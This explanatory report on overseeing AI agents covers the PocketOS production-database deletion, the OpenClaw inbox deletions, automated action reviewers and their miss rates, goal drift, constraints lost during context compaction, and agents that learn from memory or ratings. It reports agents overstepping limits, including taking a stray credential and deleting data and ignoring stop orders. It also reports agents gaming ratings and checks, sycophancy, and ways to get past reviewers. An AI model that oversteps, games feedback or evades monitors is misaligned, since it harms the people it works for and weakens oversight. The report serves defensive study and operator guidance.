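On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It searched for an access token (a digital key), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a deletion request to Railway,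 the company that hosted the data. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the newest copy Crane could still use was three months old.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, far faster than the four and a half hours in the purchasing example, but it made no difference because a single action had already done all the harm. The exposure formula measures how many further actions an agent takes while people catch up. When the first action does all the damage, even immediate detection is too late, and the only useful controls are those that work before the action takes effect.

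*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms the central facts. The agent found a valid token on the user's machine, and Railway's system carried out the deletion at once, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens already existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account.

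Railway also kept backups at another site, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery. The length of the disruption is uncertain. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post that figure is the time Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with large gaps in its records.

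Crane is the only source for the nine seconds, the agent's task and the effect on customers. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. But if Crane's description of the set-up is right, the agent had an instruction against destructive commands and ran one anyway.

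A token limited to the task would have prevented the deletion, as would a confirmation step that only a person could complete. Railway responded by delaying every deletion by 48 hours, including those requested by software. An agent can still request a deletion, but people have time to notice and step in. A bank that held the purchasing agent's payments until the next morning would also give the company time to step in.

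### Lessons from automated trading

Financial firms faced the problem of software acting faster than people can respond long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because ordinary software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

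When Knight installed new code on its eight order-routing servers, a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function had originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest the function. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete, turning 212 of them into more than 4 million trades, at roughly 1,500 a second.

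Knight had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff quickly saw a large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

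Most of the 45 minutes was therefore response time. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the bad orders multiplied. Knight was losing about $10 million per minute of trading, so disconnecting first and diagnosing afterwards would have been far cheaper. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight had automatic shutdowns, but only for certain strategies in one trading group.

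An automatic stop had worked two years earlier, in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading made the program sell faster, even when that trading was a sign of trouble. The price of the contracts fell 5.1% in 13 minutes.

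At 2:45:28 the exchange's software detected the danger of a cascade and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes they rose 6.4%. The pause was too short for a person to review anything, but it worked because it gave other computers time to enter buy orders.

In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, credited the exchange for its five-second trading pause but doubted that five seconds would always be enough. During the crash, many trading firms had shut down their systems until senior staff could review them. If buyers withdrew from the futures market in the same way, a short pause might end before any returned, so the panel suggested considering a second, longer one. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short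 automatic pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening.

The five-second pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. US exchanges then began pausing trading in individual shares for at least five minutes after a price moved 10% within five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee noted that a single mistaken trade could trigger such a pause, which did nothing to prevent the trade itself.

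An automatic pause can nearly eliminate both detection delay and response time if the fault crosses a threshold someone set in advance. For example, the purchasing agent could pause whenever it spent more than twice the usual amount in an hour. Unlike the exchange's pause, this one would have to last until a person arrived, because no other buyer or seller would correct the agent's orders. The pause also would not recall payments already sent to the bank.

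### Automated reviewers

Thresholds catch only what an operator can measure. Developers have begun to use a second AI system to review each action at the speed of the agent. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. Before auto mode, users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

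Auto mode directly allows harmless actions, such as reading and searching files. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because people can review and reverse them later. A language model classifier decides whether to block any other action, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about only the actions that the first flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts a person to step in.

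The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action it should block. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because they may contain planted instructions. Without those results, however, the classifier can miss some of the agent's mistakes. If the purchasing agent misread a price list, a classifier of this design would receive the order but not the list, so it could not detect the error.

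Adding the second pass reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. These miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% for such cases.

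An operator with spare reviewers might prefer the stricter setting, which uses the first pass alone. If the error rates from coding also held for purchasing, which nobody has tested, the first pass alone would wrongly block 51 of the agent's 600 actions an hour, compared with two or three for both passes together. With the six payments, people would have 57 actions to examine, which is just within their capacity of 60 but leaves almost no time for random checks.

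OpenAI's automated reviewer judges only the actions that would take its coding agent outside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may work freely. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 reached the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way, so only three cases came to a person. Overall, the agent stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. A purchasing agent would gain less from the sandbox, because its orders and payments all take effect outside it.

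Independent researchers found much higher miss rates for auto mode on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, which led to 253 actions that changed something. The classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it examined, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's ordinary traffic.

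| Test of an automated reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: attacks devised by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: invented cases of an agent overreaching | 9.7% |
| Anthropic: plainly dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Anthropic: real cases of Claude overreaching | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues: tasks with unclear permission | 81% |

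The spread arises mainly because some actions are dangerous in themselves, while others are dangerous only because nobody authorised them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, the classifier would treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Ji and colleagues built their tasks around this kind of doubt about what the user has authorised, and they say their result reflects a different workload rather than contradicting Anthropic's.

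Gaps in coverage made the result worse. Auto mode never sends edits to project files to the classifier, and these edits made up 36.8% of the actions. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing a file. But even among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic has changed the classifier since these April tests, so the current version may do better. In the exercise with Apollo Research, giving the classifier more information about the environment cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

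Some evidence from real use favours auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

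### What people still have to check

Putting a person behind the automated reviewer adds less protection than one might expect. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those, so the other 110 would have passed both checks. People who own the data at stake may be more careful, but someone who approves prompts by reflex adds little protection.

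Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. They also warn that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

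An automated reviewer could check most of the purchasing agent's 600 actions an hour. The two people would still check the six payments, the actions the reviewer blocked, and a random sample of those it approved. They need the sample because any bad actions the reviewer missed will be among those it approved, and because its misses are unlikely to be independent, since a reviewer that wrongly accepts one order by the crate will probably accept the next hundred.

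The company should also test its human reviewers. Anthropic's experiment swapped the text of one prompt for a dangerous command that could never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. An operator can do the same with false invoices that lead to no real payment. Two people have plenty of time to examine six payments an hour, but if they approve 17 of 20 planted invoices, the approval gate is not working.

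## Checking whether an agent still follows its limits late in a long task

The two reviewers see every payment the purchasing agent makes but only a fraction of its other actions. For the rest, the company relies on limits it wrote into the instructions, such as getting three quotes before every order or asking before using a new supplier. An agent that follows these limits in the first hour of a task may break them in the tenth, even if nobody has changed the model or the instructions. Passing a test early in a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent will still follow its limits near the end.

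### How behaviour changes while the model stays the same

A model's weights stay fixed while it works, but the text it takes in differs at every step. Ying and colleagues write this as

aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ),

which means that the agent draws its action a at step t from a set of probabilities that depend on Hₜ, the text in its context at that moment. The weights determine π, which stays the same throughout the task. After some hours, the agent's own actions and their results make up almost all of Hₜ. (Stored memory and model updates can also change an agent from one task to the next.)

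As this history grows, agents follow some instructions less often. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a scripted job, finding a fault in a web application, along with eight formatting rules, and tested them at points up to the 25th turn. The rules stayed in the context throughout. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its answers at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with separate data for each rule showed this split between prohibitions and requirements, while the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. The main runs also loaded 20 tool descriptions that the job didn't need, so an agent with fewer tools may keep obeying prohibitions for longer. Nobody knows whether agents would stop obeying a ban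 on large payments as quickly as a ban on bullet points.

An agent can also start to treat a subgoal as its main goal. Suppose the purchasing agent, which is meant to seek the lowest cost, falls behind and sensibly decides to clear its open orders. After 200 steps of this, nearly everything in its context is about the queue, and it may keep choosing the fastest supplier over the cheapest even after it has caught up.

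An agent's earlier lapses become examples for it to follow, because language models tend to continue the patterns in their context. If a supplier's website is down one morning and the agent places an order with only two quotes, that order stays in its context as an example of how to place one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their context contains their own past errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully fix this. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped considerably, but that works only for tasks in which the agent doesn't need to know what happened earlier.

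Compaction can remove a limit while keeping the task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to Yue's account, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue also told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Yue told it to stop three times within three minutes, but it carried on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that it deleted hundreds of emails before Yue physically intervened.

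The explanation relies on Yue's own account and may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she found in the agent's files, and later wondered whether she had missed one.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, so these changes are hard to catch as they happen. A check at the end of the task will find the drift, but by then the agent may have made 60 payments.

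### The first measurements of goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. In each simulated quarter, the agent bought and sold shares. Its instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles gave it reasons to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly instructed it to change its goal.

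The researchers compared each run with one in which the agent was not put under pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available money into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. They tested four models, now well out of date, with 20 runs in each setting. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93, depending on the model and the goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply.

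A harder version tested whether a subgoal would take over. The instructions told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of chasing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps, and in the hardest setting it held to the goal for more than 100,000 tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, each about three-quarters of an English word.)

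Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action. They would stop buying the wrong shares but fail to sell the ones they already held. A reviewer who looks only at a purchasing agent's new orders would miss a similar fault, such as a standing order the agent should have cancelled.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Replacing the profit phase with one token repeated for the same length produced little drift, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. Replacing the agent's own messages with random strings produced much more drift, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive. They also advise against using the test to compare newer models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's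 low drift scores showed that the simulation was too simple to measure drift reliably in such capable models.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models mostly pass the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models released up to late 2025. Only GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, drifted over 30 steps of pressure.

They then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. The instructions still stated the right goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reason at length before acting did better, though only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the goal. When the inherited run included a long phase with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Most of the others identified the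 right goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept the wrong ones already in the portfolio.

This kind of handover happens whenever a company uses a cheap model for routine work and a stronger one for the rest. If the purchasing agent's night-time model has been skipping quotes for eight hours, a stronger model that takes over the same history in the morning may skip them too. Starting the morning model with the original instructions and a list of open orders from the company's own records would be safer.

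In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 steps without sending it a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. An operator who edits a running agent's instructions therefore can't assume the agent will follow the new ones.

The effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the task. In a second simulation, where agents ordered an emergency room queue, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. The first handover test also relied on a single drifted run, so a different run might have misled different models.

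An agent that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another. GPT-5 mini did well in the trading simulation, but in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) it drifted more than the other models tested when the pressure appealed to a safety-related value such as security or privacy. Arike and colleagues had also found that appeals to being helpful or avoiding harm worked better than blunt demands. A purchasing agent might therefore ignore a supplier who insists on immediate payment, but pay one who says a hospital will otherwise run out of gloves.

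### What agents do when the limits are missing

In those experiments, the limits or goals stayed in the agent's context. Ying and colleagues tested what happens without them, using FORGE-BENCH, a set of simulated workplaces where agents did ordinary jobs such as sorting email or preparing a software release. The researchers varied whether the agent was under time pressure, whether a summary of its history left out the limits, and whether a tool for doing something forbidden became available partway through. The agent could always finish safely, even if that meant reporting a problem and waiting.

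Each of five models did six kinds of job under all eight combinations of conditions, five times each, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table groups the runs by the two conditions that mattered most, with 300 in each row.

| Limits in the agent's context | Forbidden action possible | Runs with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Time pressure made a smaller difference. It raised the rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and the forbidden action was possible.

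The researchers then tried ten other kinds of job, all with time pressure and a forbidden action available. Agents took the forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs without the limits and in none of 250 runs with the limits restored. To test whether shortening the history was itself harmful, the researchers compared two kinds of summary in the four jobs where agents had failed most often. Agents took the forbidden action in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in 0% when it included them. In procurement, one of the four jobs, agents placed binding orders without permission in 80% of runs after the incomplete summary.

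The researchers removed the limits on purpose and simulated every tool, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail in real use. In one case, the incomplete summary said to restore a failed service and mentioned that a direct rollback was available, but left out the instruction to wait for the release owner. An agent with only that summary has little reason to wait, and a new employee given the same note might not wait either. Still, some models were more cautious than others. In the ten additional jobs, hy4-preview lost control in 30% of runs without the limits, and MiniMax-M2.7 did in 92%.

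The agents' status messages gave no sign that a limit was missing. In one run an agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on the next turn.

### How often compaction loses a limit

FORGE-BENCH does not show how often ordinary compaction would produce such a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) let coding agents summarise their own work during long programming tasks. They checked each summary for three rules: no copying of the reference program, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

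Task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the number of compactions, so an operator who judged these agents by their results would not have noticed that rules were missing. The missing rules also did not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

Summaries kept more in sessions with real users. In 44 recorded coding sessions, the next summary preserved 81% of the 269 user instructions. It dropped only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the limits. It can also recover much of the task by rereading its files, whereas a user's prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

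Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Lost in Context Compaction*, where summaries kept only 17% of limits on average. This is closer to a worst case, because they mostly used small open models and usually placed a single limit at the very start of a history of about 100,000 tokens. Limits generally survived more often when they were near the end of the history or when the user had marked them as important.

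An agent doesn't always break a limit that is missing from the summary. Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's request with an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so without permission after compaction in 30. These included 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the limit (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

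Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same average effect across seven models and nine tasks. No model broke a rule while the rule was in its context, but after one compaction they did so in 30% of runs. In a separate test with repeated compaction, violations reached 78% after four rounds. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, compared with six points for general safety norms. Even without instructions, most models will refuse to reveal a customer's social security number, but they can't guess a company's spending limit. Agents broke a $100 limit on purchases in 43% of the 21 runs that tested it. Chen forced the summaries to be very short, which probably raised these figures.

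Whether an agent follows its limits can depend more on the model that writes its summaries than on the model that acts on them. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who has another model write the summaries to save money needs to test the two models together.

Even a low rate of loss adds up over a long task. Suppose the purchasing agent compacts its history every half hour, and each compaction keeps a given limit with probability 0.98. After ten hours and 20 compactions, the limit is still in the context with probability

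0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If the company has set ten limits and compaction drops each one independently, all ten survive with probability

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02.

On average, the agent keeps 6.7 of its ten limits. For a 95% chance of keeping all ten, each compaction would have to preserve each limit with probability 0.99974, meaning a given limit could be lost only about once in 3,900 compactions.

This example assumes that a summary drops each limit independently of the others. Salle and colleagues found that losses were close to independent within each model. GPT-5.4 dropped each rule 59% of the time on average, so independent losses would remove all three rules from 20% of its summaries, and the actual figure was 25%. The assumption matters because if a poor summary tended to drop every limit at once, the chance of keeping all ten would be closer to 0.67 than to 0.02.

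A constant rate of loss fits the data less well. The first compaction kept 69% of the rules. At that rate, only about 3% would remain after the tenth, but the summaries still contained 36%. This is partly because the average combines models that lose most of the rules immediately with one that keeps most of them. An operator should therefore measure losses at several points in a task instead of extrapolating from the first compaction.

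### Testing the limits during a task

The operator should first write each limit so that it can be tested, such as "ask before paying a supplier for the first time" rather than "be careful with new suppliers". The list should separate prohibitions from requirements, since Gamage's results show that an agent can meet every requirement while breaking a prohibition. It should also include things the agent has to cancel or undo. The list will still miss any limit that nobody thought to write down. For example, an experienced buyer would know not to order two years' supply of something that spoils in a month, but the company may never have told the agent this.

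The operator should then test the limits after every compaction, and at least once an hour. Searching the new summary for each limit is quick, but it shows only whether the limit is there, not whether the agent obeys it. To test whether the agent obeys a limit, the operator can copy its current context, connect the copy to dummy tools, and give it a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the limit. This test moves no money and leaves no trace in the working agent's history. Asking the agent to state its limits is a poor substitute, because many of the models Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it.

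These tests can miss rare failures. If an agent passes n independent tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 60 straight passes, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 5%. The agent may also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

To detect drift, the operator needs to run the same tests in the first hour and the tenth and compare the results. A fall from 19 passes out of 20 to 17 could easily be due to chance, but a fall to 13 probably isn't. This comparison can't reveal a limit that the agent ignored from the start. It also fails if the agent inherited a history in which drift had already occurred, because the early results then include that drift. Running the same tests on a fresh agent that has only the instructions would expose the inherited drift.

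### Keeping the limits in force

After each compaction, ordinary software should copy the limits word for word from a stored list into the agent's context. In Chen's experiments, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. In a further test on three of the models, agents with the restated limits still completed 99% of their permitted actions.

Restating the limit worked less well in the inbox experiment, where it reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 in 100 to 13. One reason may be that a summary can misstate the task as well as omit the limit. In one session the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. Restoring the original request along with the limits is therefore worthwhile.

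A fixed list also misses limits that a user adds during the task. To catch these, Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any limit to a separate list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the limits, depending on the type of task. When the researchers added this list to the summary and gave agents a choice between a permitted and a forbidden option, the agents chose the permitted one at least 93% of the time. With the summary alone, they chose it about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

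Restating limits doesn't remove earlier lapses from the history, and the agent can still treat them as examples. Limits can also fade during a long stretch without compaction, so Gamage recommends restating them at regular intervals as well. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, or the software will keep restoring a limit that the company has since changed.

The most important limits need to be enforced outside the model, for instance through the permissions on the agent's accounts. In FORGE-BENCH, no agent lost control in the 600 runs where it had no tool for the forbidden action, even though half of those runs also lacked the limits. A bank that rejects any payment above $5,000 without a second signature will do so regardless of what the agent's summary contains.

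Outside enforcement works only for limits that software can check. A bank can't judge whether a supplier is reliable, and if it limits each payment but not the total, an agent can split a $9,000 order into two payments that are each under the limit. Agents may also get the same result another way, as Claude Code did when it edited files directly because the usual command was unavailable.

If a test fails, the company should pause the agent's payments and restart the agent from its original instructions and the company's own records, because the old history would still contain the lapses even if a correction were added. The fault may have begun at any time since the last successful test, so with hourly tests the two reviewers have up to 600 actions to examine, or ten hours' work. They should begin with the six payments.

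## Tracking changes in an agent's behaviour over weeks and months

Restarting the purchasing agent from its original instructions clears the history of one task, but leaves in place the notes it saved for later tasks and any changes the supplier has made to the model. The agent can therefore pass every hourly test today and still behave differently from the version the company approved in January.

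Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list this kind of drift among their warning signs. They describe a model gradually losing alignment (the fit between what a system does and what people want from it) over rounds of deployment and user feedback. Their main evidence is a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. Such a comparison can show that behaviour changed, but not that deployment or feedback caused the change. Later experiments give better evidence because they compare agents with and without a particular change.

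### How behaviour changes between tasks

An agent's behaviour can change from one task to the next because:

- it reads memories that it stored during earlier work;
- it rewrites its own instructions or tools;
- it learns from users' ratings, or the supplier retrains the model on them;
- the supplier updates the model or the software around it;
- it picks up habits from other agents.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent self-evolving if its own experience updates something it will reuse, such as its memory, tools or weights, and so changes what it does later. A purchasing agent that keeps a file of notes on suppliers fits this definition, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as changing itself.

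### Experiments on agents that learn from their work

Several studies tested agents that had learned from ordinary, harmless tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) and *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents could save lessons from their past work. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), they wrote a note for later sessions. In *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), they could also rewrite their instructions and tools.

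| Study and model | What could change | Over how long | Safety measure | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | Saved strategies | 3 rounds | Refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | Sequence of work steps | 20 rounds | Refused to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Saved lessons | Updated as it worked | Carried out harmful requests | 37% | 51% |
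| Liang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One saved note | 1 session | Acted without a necessary check | Under 1% | 66–81% |
| Das and colleagues, three models | Instructions, memory or tools | About 5 tasks | Failed a safety test | 24% | 32% |

The rows are not comparable because each study used its own tests, and some researchers looked for tests that would expose a failure. Das and colleagues searched for cases that the changed agent would fail and the unchanged one would pass. In their final set, changed agents failed 44% of the tests and unchanged agents failed none, partly because of how the cases were chosen. The table gives the rates for all the versions they tried, which is a fairer comparison.

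Liang and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the case of the purchasing agent. Suppose a manager clearing out old draft orders tells the agent to stop asking before each deletion. Users in the experiment made similar remarks while agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. The agent saved a note, and a new session began with that note and a high-stakes task. In one simulated case, the agent sent $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account.

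Part of the problem was how agents wrote the notes, since 93% of the 599 notes gave broader permission than the user had given. But agents that received the full transcript instead of a note also acted unsafely more often, so exact records would not solve the problem. Reading the notes would not reliably identify the risk either, because a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. Most of the models tested were Claude models, and the researchers designed the scenarios to be risky, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

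Saved experience can make an agent less careful even when it contains no remark to misapply. All seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested carried out more harmful requests after saving lessons from harmless tasks, and none recovered its original level of safety as it continued to learn. GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful requests with its saved lessons and 38% when the researchers replaced them with extra instructions of the same length, so the content mattered more than the length. They attribute the effect to records of completed tasks showing agents how to act but not when to hold back. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm but made agents refuse harmless requests too. Some of the increase also reflects greater competence. In up to 39% of the cases they examined, depending on the model and test, the lessons had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete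 a task it had previously failed.

A change that improves an agent's results can have a harmful side effect. In Shao and colleagues' second experiment, software rearranged an agent's work steps to raise its programming scores. The winning arrangement generated three answers and picked one. This seemingly harmless step could favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful one when the request was harmful.

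In Das and colleagues' final set, agents that had rewritten their tools failed 56% of the safety tests, compared with 39% for agents that had rewritten their instructions and 37% for those that had rewritten their memory. One agent built a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, instead of by default. Faults in tools are also especially hard to spot. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless even when the tool is faulty.

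### Learning from ratings

An agent that learns from ratings may learn to get good ratings rather than do good work. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that remembered its past cases and how customers had rated them. They tested it every ten rounds with ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Ten queries are too few to date the change precisely, but it was more sudden than in another of their experiments, where models that retrained their own weights became less safe gradually over 200 steps.

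Some suppliers use the same kind of feedback to retrain the model itself. In March 2026, Cursor, whose coding tool PocketOS was using when it lost its database, described a process that trains its model on user interactions and produces a new version every five hours. At that pace, an operator who tests the agent once a week compares versions more than 30 releases apart. According to a summary on daily.dev, the model learned to make broken tool calls to avoid penalties, and to ask needless questions instead of making edits.

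### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the fault passed the release tests. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

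The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. A trial that measures whether users like a model is badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because sycophancy can make users like a model more.

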